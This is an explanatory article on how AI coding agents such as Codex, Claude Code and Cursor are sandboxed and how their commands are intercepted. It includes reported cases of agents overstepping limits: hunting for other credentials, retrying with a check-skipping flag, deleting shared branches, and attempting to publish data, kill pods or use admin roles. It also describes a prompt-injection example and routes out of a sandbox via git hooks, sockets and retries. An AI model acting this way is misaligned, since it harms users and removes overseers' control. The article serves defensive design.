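# Sandboxing and command interception for AI coding agents

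## How a coding agent runs commands and where limits can be set

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands. The results of each step affect what the model does next. Two widely used agents, Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, can run on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the user could, including build tools, system utilities and git, the program most developers use to record and share versions of their code. A wrong command can therefore delete work, leak a password or damage a system that other people depend on.

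Sandboxing and command interception are ways to contain that risk. Sandboxing means running a program under limits it is not supposed to be able to lift. Command interception means stopping a command after the model requests it and before it starts, so that a rule, a person or another model can examine it. Following one ordinary command from start to finish shows where each can act. The example here is `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's automated tests.

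### The path of one command

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program that sends the model context, carries out its requests and returns the results. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's Codex. When a user types "fix the failing tests", Codex puts the message at the end of a longer prompt and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. One is a shell tool, to which the model can pass a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit. Codex also includes a note on which folders are writable, whether commands may use the network and when to ask the user for permission. The note doesn't enforce these rules, so if the model ignored it, only the limits the harness had set up would restrict its commands.

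The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it is a few lines of JSON, a plain-text data format, containing the name of the shell tool, the command `npm test`, the directory and an identifier. The command has not run yet, so the harness can still refuse the request or show it to somebody.

If the harness goes ahead, it starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. Usually this process is a shell, a program that reads command lines and starts other programs. The shell starts npm, which looks up the "test" command in the project's `package.json` file and starts another shell to run it. That command often starts a test runner, which may start several worker processes to finish faster. The code that opens a file or contacts a database can therefore be running four or five levels below the command that the model requested.

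None of these processes can reach the disk or the network directly, because the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls both. To open a file, make a connection or start another process, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel then checks whether the process's user account has the right to do this. This check does little to limit a coding agent, because every process in the chain runs under the developer's account and has the developer's rights. Ordinary file permissions keep a test script out of other users' files, but they don't stop it from reading the private keys of the person who launched it. The processes also inherit environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the processes it starts and that often hold passwords or access tokens.

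When the tests finish, the results go back to the model. Each program writes to an output stream and an error stream and ends with an exit code, which is zero on success. Sample code that OpenAI publishes for developers of other harnesses collects both streams and adds a line if the exit code is not zero. Codex appends the output to the conversation, under the identifier of the original tool call, and queries the model again. The model can then read that two tests failed, edit a file and request `npm test` again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

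Bolin says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, more than most people would read carefully. The text these calls return could also give an attacker a way in, because test output and web page contents enter the same prompt as the user's instructions.

### Where a limit can act

The first place to set a limit is in the harness, while the command is still text. A permission rule can match the text against a pattern and then allow the call, refuse it or prompt the user for approval. A hook, a user-supplied program that the harness runs at a fixed point, can apply any test its author chooses. A reviewer model can assess the command against the user's request. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who write their own harness, tells them to sandbox commands or check them against strict lists of allowed and forbidden commands before passing them to the shell.

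A check based on a command's text may miss most of what the command does. Anthropic's documentation gives `npm test` as an example of a trusted command that users might allow in advance, and most of the time that is reasonable. But `npm test` runs whatever test script `package.json` defines at that moment, and the agent may have just edited `package.json` or the tests themselves.

The harness can also set limits when it launches a process, by having the operating system start it under restrictions, which is called a command sandbox. The kernel applies the restrictions to system calls, so they hold however the command is worded. Child processes inherit them, so everything that `npm test` starts, directly or indirectly, is restricted too. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, says that git, package managers and test runners run within the same boundaries when Codex starts them.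 The sandbox does not cover tools that the harness reaches by another route. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into an agent, have to provide their own safeguards.

Putting the harness and all its tools inside one boundary closes that gap. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network, but the processes still share the kernel of the host, the computer they run on. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so code inside it makes system calls to that kernel instead of the host's. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this machine has a separate file system and a separate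 process table (the kernel's list of running programs). It can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and Claude's own.

Limits can also be set on network access. Even a well-isolated test run may need to download a package, and one open connection is enough to leak a file or change something on a remote server. An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that handles all of the sandbox's network traffic and blocks connections to unapproved destinations. Anthropic limited file and network access together when it added sandboxing to Claude Code, as its *Beyond permission prompts* describes.

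### Checks and sandboxes

Permission rules, approval prompts and reviewer models are checks that determine whether an action starts, while a sandbox limits what the action can do once it is running. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that engineers build around language models, lists isolation, approval gates and permission settings as separate aspects of a harness. Yet under isolation it cites Claude Code's permission modes, which range from full autonomy to the user's approval of every tool call. Those modes are checks, because they don't limit what a command can do after the user has approved it.

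A bug could make a test's clean-up step delete the developer's home directory instead of a temporary folder. A check that examines only `npm test` will very probably allow the command, and the deletion will then run with the developer's full permissions. A sandbox that permits writing only in the workspace, the project directory where the agent is meant to work, makes the kernel block the deletion even if nobody foresaw the bug.

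The same sandbox would not protect a day's uncommitted work inside the workspace, or stop a forced git push from overwriting the shared history on a server it allows connections to. A check on the command works better against the push, because the danger is visible in the command's text. Whether the push is wrong depends on what the user wanted, which the kernel has no information about.

In its account of containment, Anthropic recommends limiting the environment first, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues for checks, because a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability and any task that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation. The two arguments are compatible, since a sandbox is dependable as long as the work can be done inside it, but much of a developer's work can't be.

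Codex keeps the two kinds of control in separate settings. One controls the sandbox, which can be read-only, allow writing in the workspace, or be turned off. The other determines whether Codex must ask the user before running any command outside a trusted set, only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never. OpenAI calls the combination of no sandbox and no questions full access. With OpenAI's lower-risk preset for local work, Codex may write in the workspace and asks before going beyond that. A request to run an action outside the sandbox is called an escalation, and it must pass a check before the action runs.

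If a check can waive the sandbox's limits, the sandbox is only as reliable as that check. Anthropic acknowledges this for Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits. That process can run a command without them if a tired user approves it or an attacker supplies a persuasive instruction.

### Why an agent might run a dangerous command

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model handles most approvals instead of the user. In its post on the design, Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and describes several incidents from an internal log.

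The agent may be overeager. It understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent, whose deployment command had failed a preliminary check, tried again with an option that skips the check. A third set out to share a script for debugging through an outside service, though the user may have considered the script confidential. Anthropic also attributes three earlier incidents to overeagerness:

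- An agent deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared git server after misinterpreting an instruction.
- An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.
- An agent attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database, the kind that serves real users.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Anthropic does not sort its log by cause, but one entry fits this description well. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Honest mistakes are not always clearly distinct from overeagerness. Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to an overeager model, but that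 incident also began with a misreading.

In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in content it reads. None of the log entries in the post is an injection. Anthropic illustrates the danger with an invented file containing instructions to send the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep secrets, to a web address "for validation".

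The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it tests every model for misalignment but did not currently see it in practice. It had seen overeager behaviour and honest mistakes in internal testing, and it tuned the reviewer model for those.

Later reports complicate that statement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced incidents in cybersecurity tests partly to two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic confirmed both in a September follow-up. Neither is quite a goal of the model's own, and the second looks like overeagerness with higher stakes. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further unintended actions,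 with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's containment post also adds a cause missing from the list of four, a user who maliciously or carelessly directs the agent to do something harmful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three newer cases from inside the company in which the reviewer model blocked Claude's actions. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

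Almost all of these cases involve something outside the developer's machine. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic's documentation warns that no such copy exists for databases or deployments. A sandbox that only blocked writes outside the workspace would have stopped few of the logged actions. To stop the rest, it would also have had to block the connection or keep the credentials from the agent.

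### Four positions

Claude Code originally asked the user before every write, shell command and network access, but users who saw many prompts became less and less attentive to them. Developers have since proposed four ways to rely less on the user's vigilance. The first is to restrict each command through the operating system, so that the agent can work without interruption inside a fixed boundary. The second is to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine that contains only what the user can accept losing. The third is to use permission rules and hooks to decide predictable cases in advance, so that a person has to decide only the rest. The fourth is to have a reviewer model judge each remaining action in the user's place, using the user's messages to determine what the user has authorised.

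Products combine these limits. Codex uses an operating-system sandbox with rules and approvals. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, where the user's permission rules apply before the reviewer model does. It also offers a sandbox for shell commands and a reference container for unattended work. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one".

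## Limiting each command through the operating system

A command sandbox restricts each shell command but leaves the agent on the developer's computer, working with the developer's own files and tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor (which makes a code editor with a built-in agent) all offer one, and engineers at each company have explained why they chose it.

Developers who limit commands through the operating system, rather than run the agent in a separate machine, do so mainly because the agent has to work on the real project. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen considered running Codex in a disposable virtual machine. Wiesen thought this would isolate the agent well but rejected it because Codex needs the user's actual copy of the code, with the tools and settings already in place. A separate machine would need its own setup and some way to pass files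 in and out.

In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland compared four options for Cursor on macOS. They found the startup delay and memory use of virtual machines unacceptable, but give no figures. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Anthropic also wanted to avoid the overhead of starting and managing a container.

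A sandbox also works without anyone judging the command. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run", even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. OpenAI similarly says that users can rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions. An agent that goes beyond its task and one that follows a prompt injection get the same error when they try to write outside the workspace.

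Anthropic's launch post described even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated" and unable to steal the user's SSH keys, the private keys for logging in to other computers. Anthropic's current documentation is more cautious, saying that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary. The default settings fit the later description better, because a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read those keys unless the user blocks it.

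### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is a sandboxing system built into macOS. Apple introduced it in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, so developers can't count on Apple to keep it. Betts and colleagues point out that important programs such as Chrome still use it. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor also use it.

To run `npm test` under Seatbelt, the harness first writes a profile, which is a list of rules about what a process may do. Each rule allows or denies one kind of operation, such as writing to a file, and can be limited to paths that match a pattern. The harness then starts Apple's `sandbox-exec` program and passes it the profile and the command. `sandbox-exec` applies the profile to itself and replaces itself with the command, so the limits are in place before any of the command's code runs. If a process later tries something the profile denies, the kernel returns an error, typically "Operation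 not permitted".

One rule in Cursor's profile blocks writes to any file whose path ends in `.git/config`. Another blocks writes anywhere in a `.cursor` directory, which contains Cursor's settings, except in five named subdirectories. Cursor generates the profile at run time from the workspace's settings, the administrator's settings, and `.cursorignore`, where users list what the agent should not see.

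Codex chooses its Seatbelt profile to match the current sandbox mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When a profile restricts reading as well as writing, Codex can add selected macOS system paths so common tools still work. If Seatbelt can't enforce the user's chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains.

### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

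Linux has no single counterpart to Seatbelt. Its kernel offers several separate mechanisms, and a program outside the kernel has to combine them.

Bubblewrap is a small program that builds a sandbox out of namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the layout of the file system or the network connections. Containers also use namespaces, but bubblewrap can apply them to a single command without administrator rights, and the command can use the programs already on the computer.

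Codex uses bubblewrap to build each command's view of the file system in layers. Bubblewrap first mounts the whole file system as read-only, then mounts the workspace and any other writable directories over it with write access. Finally, it mounts protected paths inside those directories, such as `.git`, as read-only. A command that tries to write to a read-only path gets the error "Read-only file system", even if the developer's account owns the file. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, and it puts each command in a network namespace that has no connection of its own, so traffic can leave only through an egress proxy.

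Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access. The process creates a ruleset, which lists paths and what the process may do under each of them, and passes it to the kernel to apply. From then on, the process can add restrictions but can't remove any. It sees the same files as before, but some operations on them fail, whereas bubblewrap rearranges the file system.

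Exceptions are awkward in Landlock because each rule grants access to a directory and everything below it. A rule that makes the workspace writable also makes the `.git` directory inside it writable. Codex now uses bubblewrap by default and falls back on Landlock only for simpler policies. If the fallback can't enforce a policy with exceptions, Codex refuses to run the command. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex was still using Landlock to control file access in November 2025.

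Cursor instead uses Landlock as its main tool and bubblewrap as the fallback. To hide the files listed in `.cursorignore`, it maps the workspace into an overlay, a layer on top of the real files, and covers each ignored file with a copy that the command can't read or change. Betts and colleagues say that finding and covering these files is the slowest part of sandboxing on Linux. Codex can be delayed too, because a rule against reading any `.env` file may require a search of the workspace before the sandbox starts. A command sandbox doesn't have to wait for a virtual machine to start, but detailed rules can slow it down.

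Seccomp runs a filter before the kernel carries out a system call. The filter checks which call it is and the numbers the process passed with it, and can reject the call. For example, it can reject every attempt to create a network connection. It can't distinguish one file from another, because a process passes a file's path as a memory address and the filter can't read the text stored there. File limits therefore have to come from bubblewrap or Landlock, with seccomp as a supplement. Codex uses seccomp to help block the network, and Cursor uses it to block unsafe calls.

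Claude Code can optionally use seccomp to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. A command with access to a socket may be able to get an unrestricted program to act for it. For example, Anthropic warns that access to the socket for Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives a command access to the host.

### How child processes inherit the limits

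On Linux, a process usually starts another program by making a copy of itself and then loading the new program into the copy. The copy keeps the original's restrictions, and loading a new program doesn't remove them. So `npm test` and every process it starts run in the same namespaces and under the same Landlock and seccomp rules, whatever an agent writes in `package.json`. Seatbelt profiles also pass from parent to child.

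Some programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. Once a process sets the "no new privileges" flag, neither it nor its descendants can gain rights by starting such a program.

Only processes that the command starts inherit its restrictions. An application that was already running outside the sandbox stays outside, and so does anything it launches. On a Mac, a command could send such an application an Apple Event, a message Mac programs use to control one another, and have it launch a program outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these messages by default.

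### A launch sequence from start to finish

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model to search and edit files with shell commands. They needed to run large numbers of model-written commands safely, and the sandbox they describe is small enough to follow in full. It needs neither Docker nor administrator rights. A command goes through these steps:

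1. A filter examines the command's text and rejects recursive deletions and fork bombs, which are processes that keep copying themselves until the computer is overloaded. Both could do harm without ever leaving the directory that the command may write to.
2. A launcher starts a child process in a new user namespace and a new network namespace. The first makes it possible to set up the second without administrator rights, and the second has no connection to the outside. The launcher also disconnects keyboard input, so a command that waits for an answer doesn't hang.
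3. The child process sets the "no new privileges" flag, checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and applies a Landlock ruleset to itself.
4. The child process changes to the task's working directory and runs the command in bash, a common shell.
5. Meanwhile, a watchdog in the parent process collects the output. If the command exceeds its time limit, which was ten seconds in the experiments, the watchdog kills it and everything it started.

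The restrictions in steps 2 and 3 come before the command in step 4, so the command never runs without them. Su and Wen state the result as four guarantees. Let P be the process and all its descendants, W the working directory, R a fixed set of system paths and T the time limit. Then:

- writes(P) ⊆ W: every write is inside the working directory.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R: every read is inside the working directory or the system paths.
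- net(P) = ∅: there is no network access.
- time(P) ≤ T: the run ends by the time limit.

The Landlock ruleset that enforces the first two grants reading and executing on each path in R, and on each path in W it also grants writing, creating and removing files.

Su and Wen's experiments measure how well the model learned, not how well the sandbox would withstand an attack. The text filter in step 1 can also miss a deletion inside a script. The second guarantee is stricter than the default in any of the three commercial products, all of which let a command read nearly the whole disk. Su and Wen could be this strict because their tasks were small, with a median of three files each in the main set. A real project may depend on compilers, libraries and configuration files in many places.

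### What the three products allow by default

Codex's read-only mode requires approval for editing files and running commands, workspace-write allows both inside the workspace without approval, and danger-full-access removes the file and network limits. Codex recommends workspace-write when started in a version-controlled directory, and read-only otherwise. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but version control makes bad edits much easier to undo.

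The following defaults come from the companies' documentation as of the dates shown. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, a mode that became the recommended default on May 29, 2026.

| | Codex (May 26, 2026) | Claude Code (October 21, 2026) | Cursor (November 24, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off | On for shell commands that can run inside it, except those on the user's allowlist |
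| Readable paths | Almost anywhere | Whole computer, except certain denied directories | Files outside the workspace as well as inside, except protected or ignored ones |
| Writable paths | Current directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp` | Working directory, a temporary directory for the user and any directories the user has added | Workspace, `/tmp` and the system's temporary directories |
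| Network | Off | No approved domains at first; a new domain needs approval | A built-in list of package managers, code hosts and similar sites |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox once it is on. The user turns it on by running `/sandbox` or changing a setting. Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if bubblewrap is missing on a Linux machine. Another setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic suggests this for organisations that require sandboxing. Codex shows a warning when bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled helper program.

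The broad reading rights include the places where developers keep credentials. Under Cursor's default, sandboxed commands can always read `~/.ssh`, the directory that usually contains a user's SSH keys, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. The access is this broad partly because even a simple command has to read programs and libraries outside the project. According to a comment in one of OpenAI's sample configurations, an agent needs directories such as `/usr/bin`, where common tools are, to get any work done.

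All three products have an option that narrows what commands can read. Codex's permission profiles, which were in beta in July 2026, let a user deny access to the whole disk and then restore read access to the workspace and a minimal set of system paths. They can also block particular files, such as every `.env` file in the project. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reading in the home directory and other places where users keep files. It can also block individual credentials, or mask them so that the command receives a placeholder. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added an option that lets sandboxed commands read only the workspace, system paths that common tools need, and paths the user has listed.

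Until the user changes these settings, network limits are the main protection for secrets. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read the SSH keys and send them out. It could also gain network access by tampering with something outside the sandbox if there were no file limits.

Users can also widen the writable area. The sample configuration in OpenAI (2026), which describes how the company runs Codex internally, makes the whole `~/development` directory writable and allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes. Developers who work across several projects then have fewer commands to approve, but a command run for one project can damage another.

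### Protected paths

A file needs to stay read-only, even in a directory where the agent may write, if a program outside the sandbox will later execute it or follow instructions in it. Writing to such a file doesn't violate the sandbox's limits at the time, but it can cause the agent's code to run later with the developer's full permissions.

The harness's own settings need write protection. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit the settings files in `.claude` could grant itself permissions. It could also add a hook or an MCP server, both of which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Codex keeps its `.codex` and `.agents` directories read-only.

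Write access to the `.git` directory can let a sandboxed command run code outside the sandbox. Besides the project's history, the directory can contain git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before it records a commit (a saved version of the code). These are separate from the hooks of an agent's harness. If a sandboxed command wrote a git hook, the script might not run until the developer typed `git commit` in an ordinary terminal, where git would run it without any sandbox. Git's configuration file can also name programs for git to run.

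Codex makes everything in `.git` read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. This simple rule also protects files that nobody has identified as dangerous, but git has to write to `.git` to record a commit, so committing requires an escalation. Claude Code and Cursor protect mainly the hooks and the configuration file, which lets the agent commit from inside the sandbox, but this approach depends on the companies having identified every file in `.git` that can cause code to run.

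Claude Code's list of protected paths is the longest of the three. Within the working directory, it includes shell startup files, the settings directories of two code editors, and files that could make git treat the whole directory as a repository with its own hooks and configuration. On Linux, Claude Code also protects listed files that don't exist yet by putting an empty read-only file in their place while a command runs. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 describes protecting `.codex` and `.agents` only where those directories already exist.

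Cursor protects JSON settings files in `.claude` as well as its own, which is sensible because a developer may use more than one agent on the same project. It leaves the `.cursor` subdirectories for rules, commands, skills and agents writable, whereas Claude Code protects the matching directories for skills, agents and commands. Files in these directories contain instructions for the model, so a change to one could influence a later session even though it grants no permissions.

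The tools also differ in whether and how the protection can be lifted. In Claude Code, the only way is to turn off file limits altogether. A project's own settings can't do that, so a downloaded project can't disable the protection. Cursor's list always applies. Codex users can explicitly override the protection of `.codex` in a permission profile.

No list of protected paths can cover everything that runs later, because the agent's job includes writing code that people will run. OpenAI therefore warns users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. For example, an agent asked to fix tests must be able to edit them. If the developer then runs `npm test` in a terminal outside the sandbox, the edited tests run with the developer's full permissions.

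### One test run under the defaults

Suppose `npm test` does four things. It reads a source file in the project and writes a build file to the project's `dist` directory. It also reads `~/.aws/credentials`, where many developers keep keys for Amazon's cloud services. Finally, it adds a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. An attacker could have hidden the last two steps in a package that the tests load.

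| Step | Codex, workspace-write mode | Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write the build file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write to `~/.zshrc` | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

When Claude Code's sandbox is off, the user's rules or the reviewer model may still block `npm test` before it starts, but once it is running, all four steps succeed.

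The sandboxes block the last step because the home directory is outside the writable area. The result could differ if the startup file were in the project, as it is for developers who keep their personal configuration files in a git repository. Claude Code's list covers a `.zshrc` in the working directory, but the list OpenAI published in May 2026 doesn't include shell startup files, so Codex would allow the write.

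The test can read the credentials in every case. Under Codex, it can't send them anywhere because the network is off. With Claude Code's sandbox on, it can't contact an attacker's server unless the user or the reviewer model approves the domain. With the sandbox off, the operating system doesn't stop the test from contacting the server. The test could also print the credentials, and the harness would then send them to the model with the rest of the output.

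If the failed write makes the test fail, the agent may conclude that the sandbox caused the failure and ask to run the same command outside it. By default, Codex requires the user's approval. Claude Code asks the user or the reviewer model, depending on the permission mode, unless the user already has a rule that allows `npm test`. Anthropic warns that such a rule also approves the retry. The command then runs outside the sandbox without a prompt and adds the line to `~/.zshrc`. To prevent this, a user can turn on strict sandbox mode, which disables these retries, or add a rule that requires a prompt for each one.

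## Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine

A command sandbox depends on the harness, which runs outside it and can rerun a command without the sandbox's restrictions. Whole-agent isolation puts the harness and everything it starts in a container or virtual machine. If the harness turns off the command sandbox for a command, that command still runs inside the container or virtual machine.

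### The case for a single boundary

Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine also isolates the tools that a command sandbox leaves out. In Claude Code, these include file-editing tools, hooks and MCP servers, so Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. The user then has to check only the shared folders, credentials and network connections that cross the boundary.

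The first version of Claude Cowork ran its harness inside a virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. According to Anthropic, no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, whereas Claude Code does have such a process.

The container software company Docker argues in *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) that operating-system sandboxes cover the agent but not the environment it needs. The agent must repeatedly leave the sandbox to install packages or manage dependencies, and the user gets an approval prompt each time. An agent running in its own machine can install packages there without these prompts.

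Many projects build and run containers as part of their tests. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for agents, therefore gives each agent a private copy of Docker inside a microVM instead of access to the host's copy.

A damaged environment is also easy to replace. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says a user can delete a sandbox and start again in seconds, with "nothing to roll back on your host". This holds for packages and settings inside the sandbox, but if the host shares a project folder with the sandbox, any file the agent deletes there is deleted from the host too.

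Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta tool, can sandbox the whole agent without a container. It starts Claude Code itself under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so hooks and MCP servers run in the sandbox too. But Claude Code needs to write to its own settings directory, so the user has to protect the sensitive files there separately.

### What separates the agent from the host

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, which weakens the separation between them. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 system calls and allows the rest. To escape, an attacker who controls the agent needs one exploitable bug in the part of the kernel that the container can reach. A careless setting, such as sharing the host's Docker socket, can expose the host without any bug.

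Containers rely on the same kernel as command sandboxes on Linux, so moving an agent into a container doesn't automatically make it safer. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely rates the isolation of containers as "setup dependent" and that of Anthropic's own sandbox runtime as good, because the runtime has secure defaults. The guide's example of a hardened container uses more than a dozen options to remove special kernel privileges, make the container's file system and the project's code read-only, cut off the network, and limit memory and the number of processes.

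gVisor, an open-source sandbox that works with Docker, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is a program that reimplements much of Linux and runs as an ordinary process on the host. When a program in the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and returns it, without involving the host's kernel. Other requests, such as reading a file, may lead the Sentry to make a system call to the host, but it never passes on the program's call directly.

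To reach the host through a kernel bug, an attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. But programs can't use kernel features that gVisor's developers haven't reimplemented.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) isolates from the host. An attacker with full control of the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the code that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards, to escape to the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that Docker Sandboxes let the agent use administrator rights inside its microVM because the hypervisor, not the guest's user accounts, protects the host.

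gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that they are always safer. The code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a system call, and the supporting programs on the host often have no sandbox of their own. Firecracker, a microVM system for cloud servers, reduces this risk by leaving out most virtual devices. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine reliably stops side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from how programs share a processor. Protection against those has to come from the hardware and the host's kernel.

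In practice, other parts of the setup may be weaker than the kernel boundary. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable across its products, while a network proxy it built itself failed. This is one company's experience, and a rare kernel bug could still be disastrous. But the report suggests that once the boundary is reasonably strong, users should focus more on what they let through it.

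### What the published designs share with the host

The designs differ most in how the agent gets the project and how the user gets the work back.

| Design | Boundary | What the agent receives | What persists | How work returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes, direct mount | MicroVM | The real project folder, writable | The folder, and the microVM until the user removes it | Edits appear on the host at once |
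| Docker Sandboxes, clone mode | MicroVM | A private clone, with the original repository readable | The microVM and clone until the user removes them | The user fetches the agent's commits with git |
| Development container | Container | The project folder, usually writable | The folder and any storage set to survive a rebuild | Edits appear on the host at once |
| Codex cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | A copy of the repository at a chosen branch or commit | Cached container state, for up to 12 hours | An answer and a list of changes, or a pull request |
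| Claude Code on the web | Virtual machine on Anthropic's servers | A fresh clone or an uploaded copy of the repository | The conversation, and a snapshot of the set-up for about seven days | A branch, a pull request or a session continued in the terminal |
| Claude.ai code execution | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | No access to the user's file system | Nothing in the container after the session | Answers and generated files in the chat |
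| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selected and Claude's own | The shared folders | Changes in the selected folder |

#### Docker Sandboxes

Docker's first preview, in November 2025, ran agents as ordinary containers inside one virtual machine. Each agent now has its own microVM. The standard command for starting one mounts the current directory directly, and Docker's *Architecture* explains that the agent sees the actual files at the same path as on the host. The files therefore don't need to be copied, and file paths in error messages also work on the host.

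Direct mount also gives the agent write access to git hooks, which Codex's and Claude Code's command sandboxes keep read-only. Replacing such a sandbox with a direct-mount microVM strengthens the boundary around the kernel but removes this protection. Changes to the hooks are easy to miss because `git diff` doesn't show them. Docker advises treating the changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

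Clone mode fixes the problem with hooks. Docker mounts the repository read-only and makes a private clone for the agent inside the microVM. It also adds the clone to the host repository as a git remote, so the user can fetch commits from it. The user's files don't change until the user merges those commits. Removing the sandbox deletes the clone, so the user must fetch the work first.

The agent can still read everything in the original directory, including `.env` files that git ignores. In both modes, local MCP servers that the user registers through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the boundary.

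#### Development containers

A development container is a container in which a code editor such as Visual Studio Code opens a project. OpenAI and Anthropic publish examples that include their agents and a firewall that allows connections only to approved destinations. The editor mounts the project folder, so the user sees changes immediately.

Rebuilding the container replaces everything else. In Anthropic's container, that includes the home directory, so a developer has to sign in to Claude Code again unless the container stores Claude Code's settings in a separate storage volume. OpenAI's example stores Codex's configuration and command history the same way.

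Data kept across container rebuilds can also preserve damage. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in an agent's memory or settings will load every time the agent starts. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that if the user turns off the agent's own checks, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the agent's login credentials. OpenAI recommends running Codex this way only with trusted repositories, although distrust of a repository is a good reason to use a container.

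#### Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web

A cloud agent works on a copy, so it can't damage the developer's computer directly. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex cloud handles a task:

1. It creates a container and checks out the repository at the chosen branch or commit.
2. It runs the user's set-up script, which can use the internet to install dependencies.
3. It removes secrets and, by default, disconnects the internet before the agent starts.
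4. The agent edits files and runs tests until it finishes, then returns an answer and a list of its changes. The user can open a pull request or ask for more work.

To save time, Codex stores the container's state after set-up and reuses it for later tasks. On business plans, everyone with access to an environment shares this cache. The design may change. OpenAI has announced that it is buying the cloud company Ona so that Codex can work for hours or days, according to Coder (2026), a company that sells development environments.

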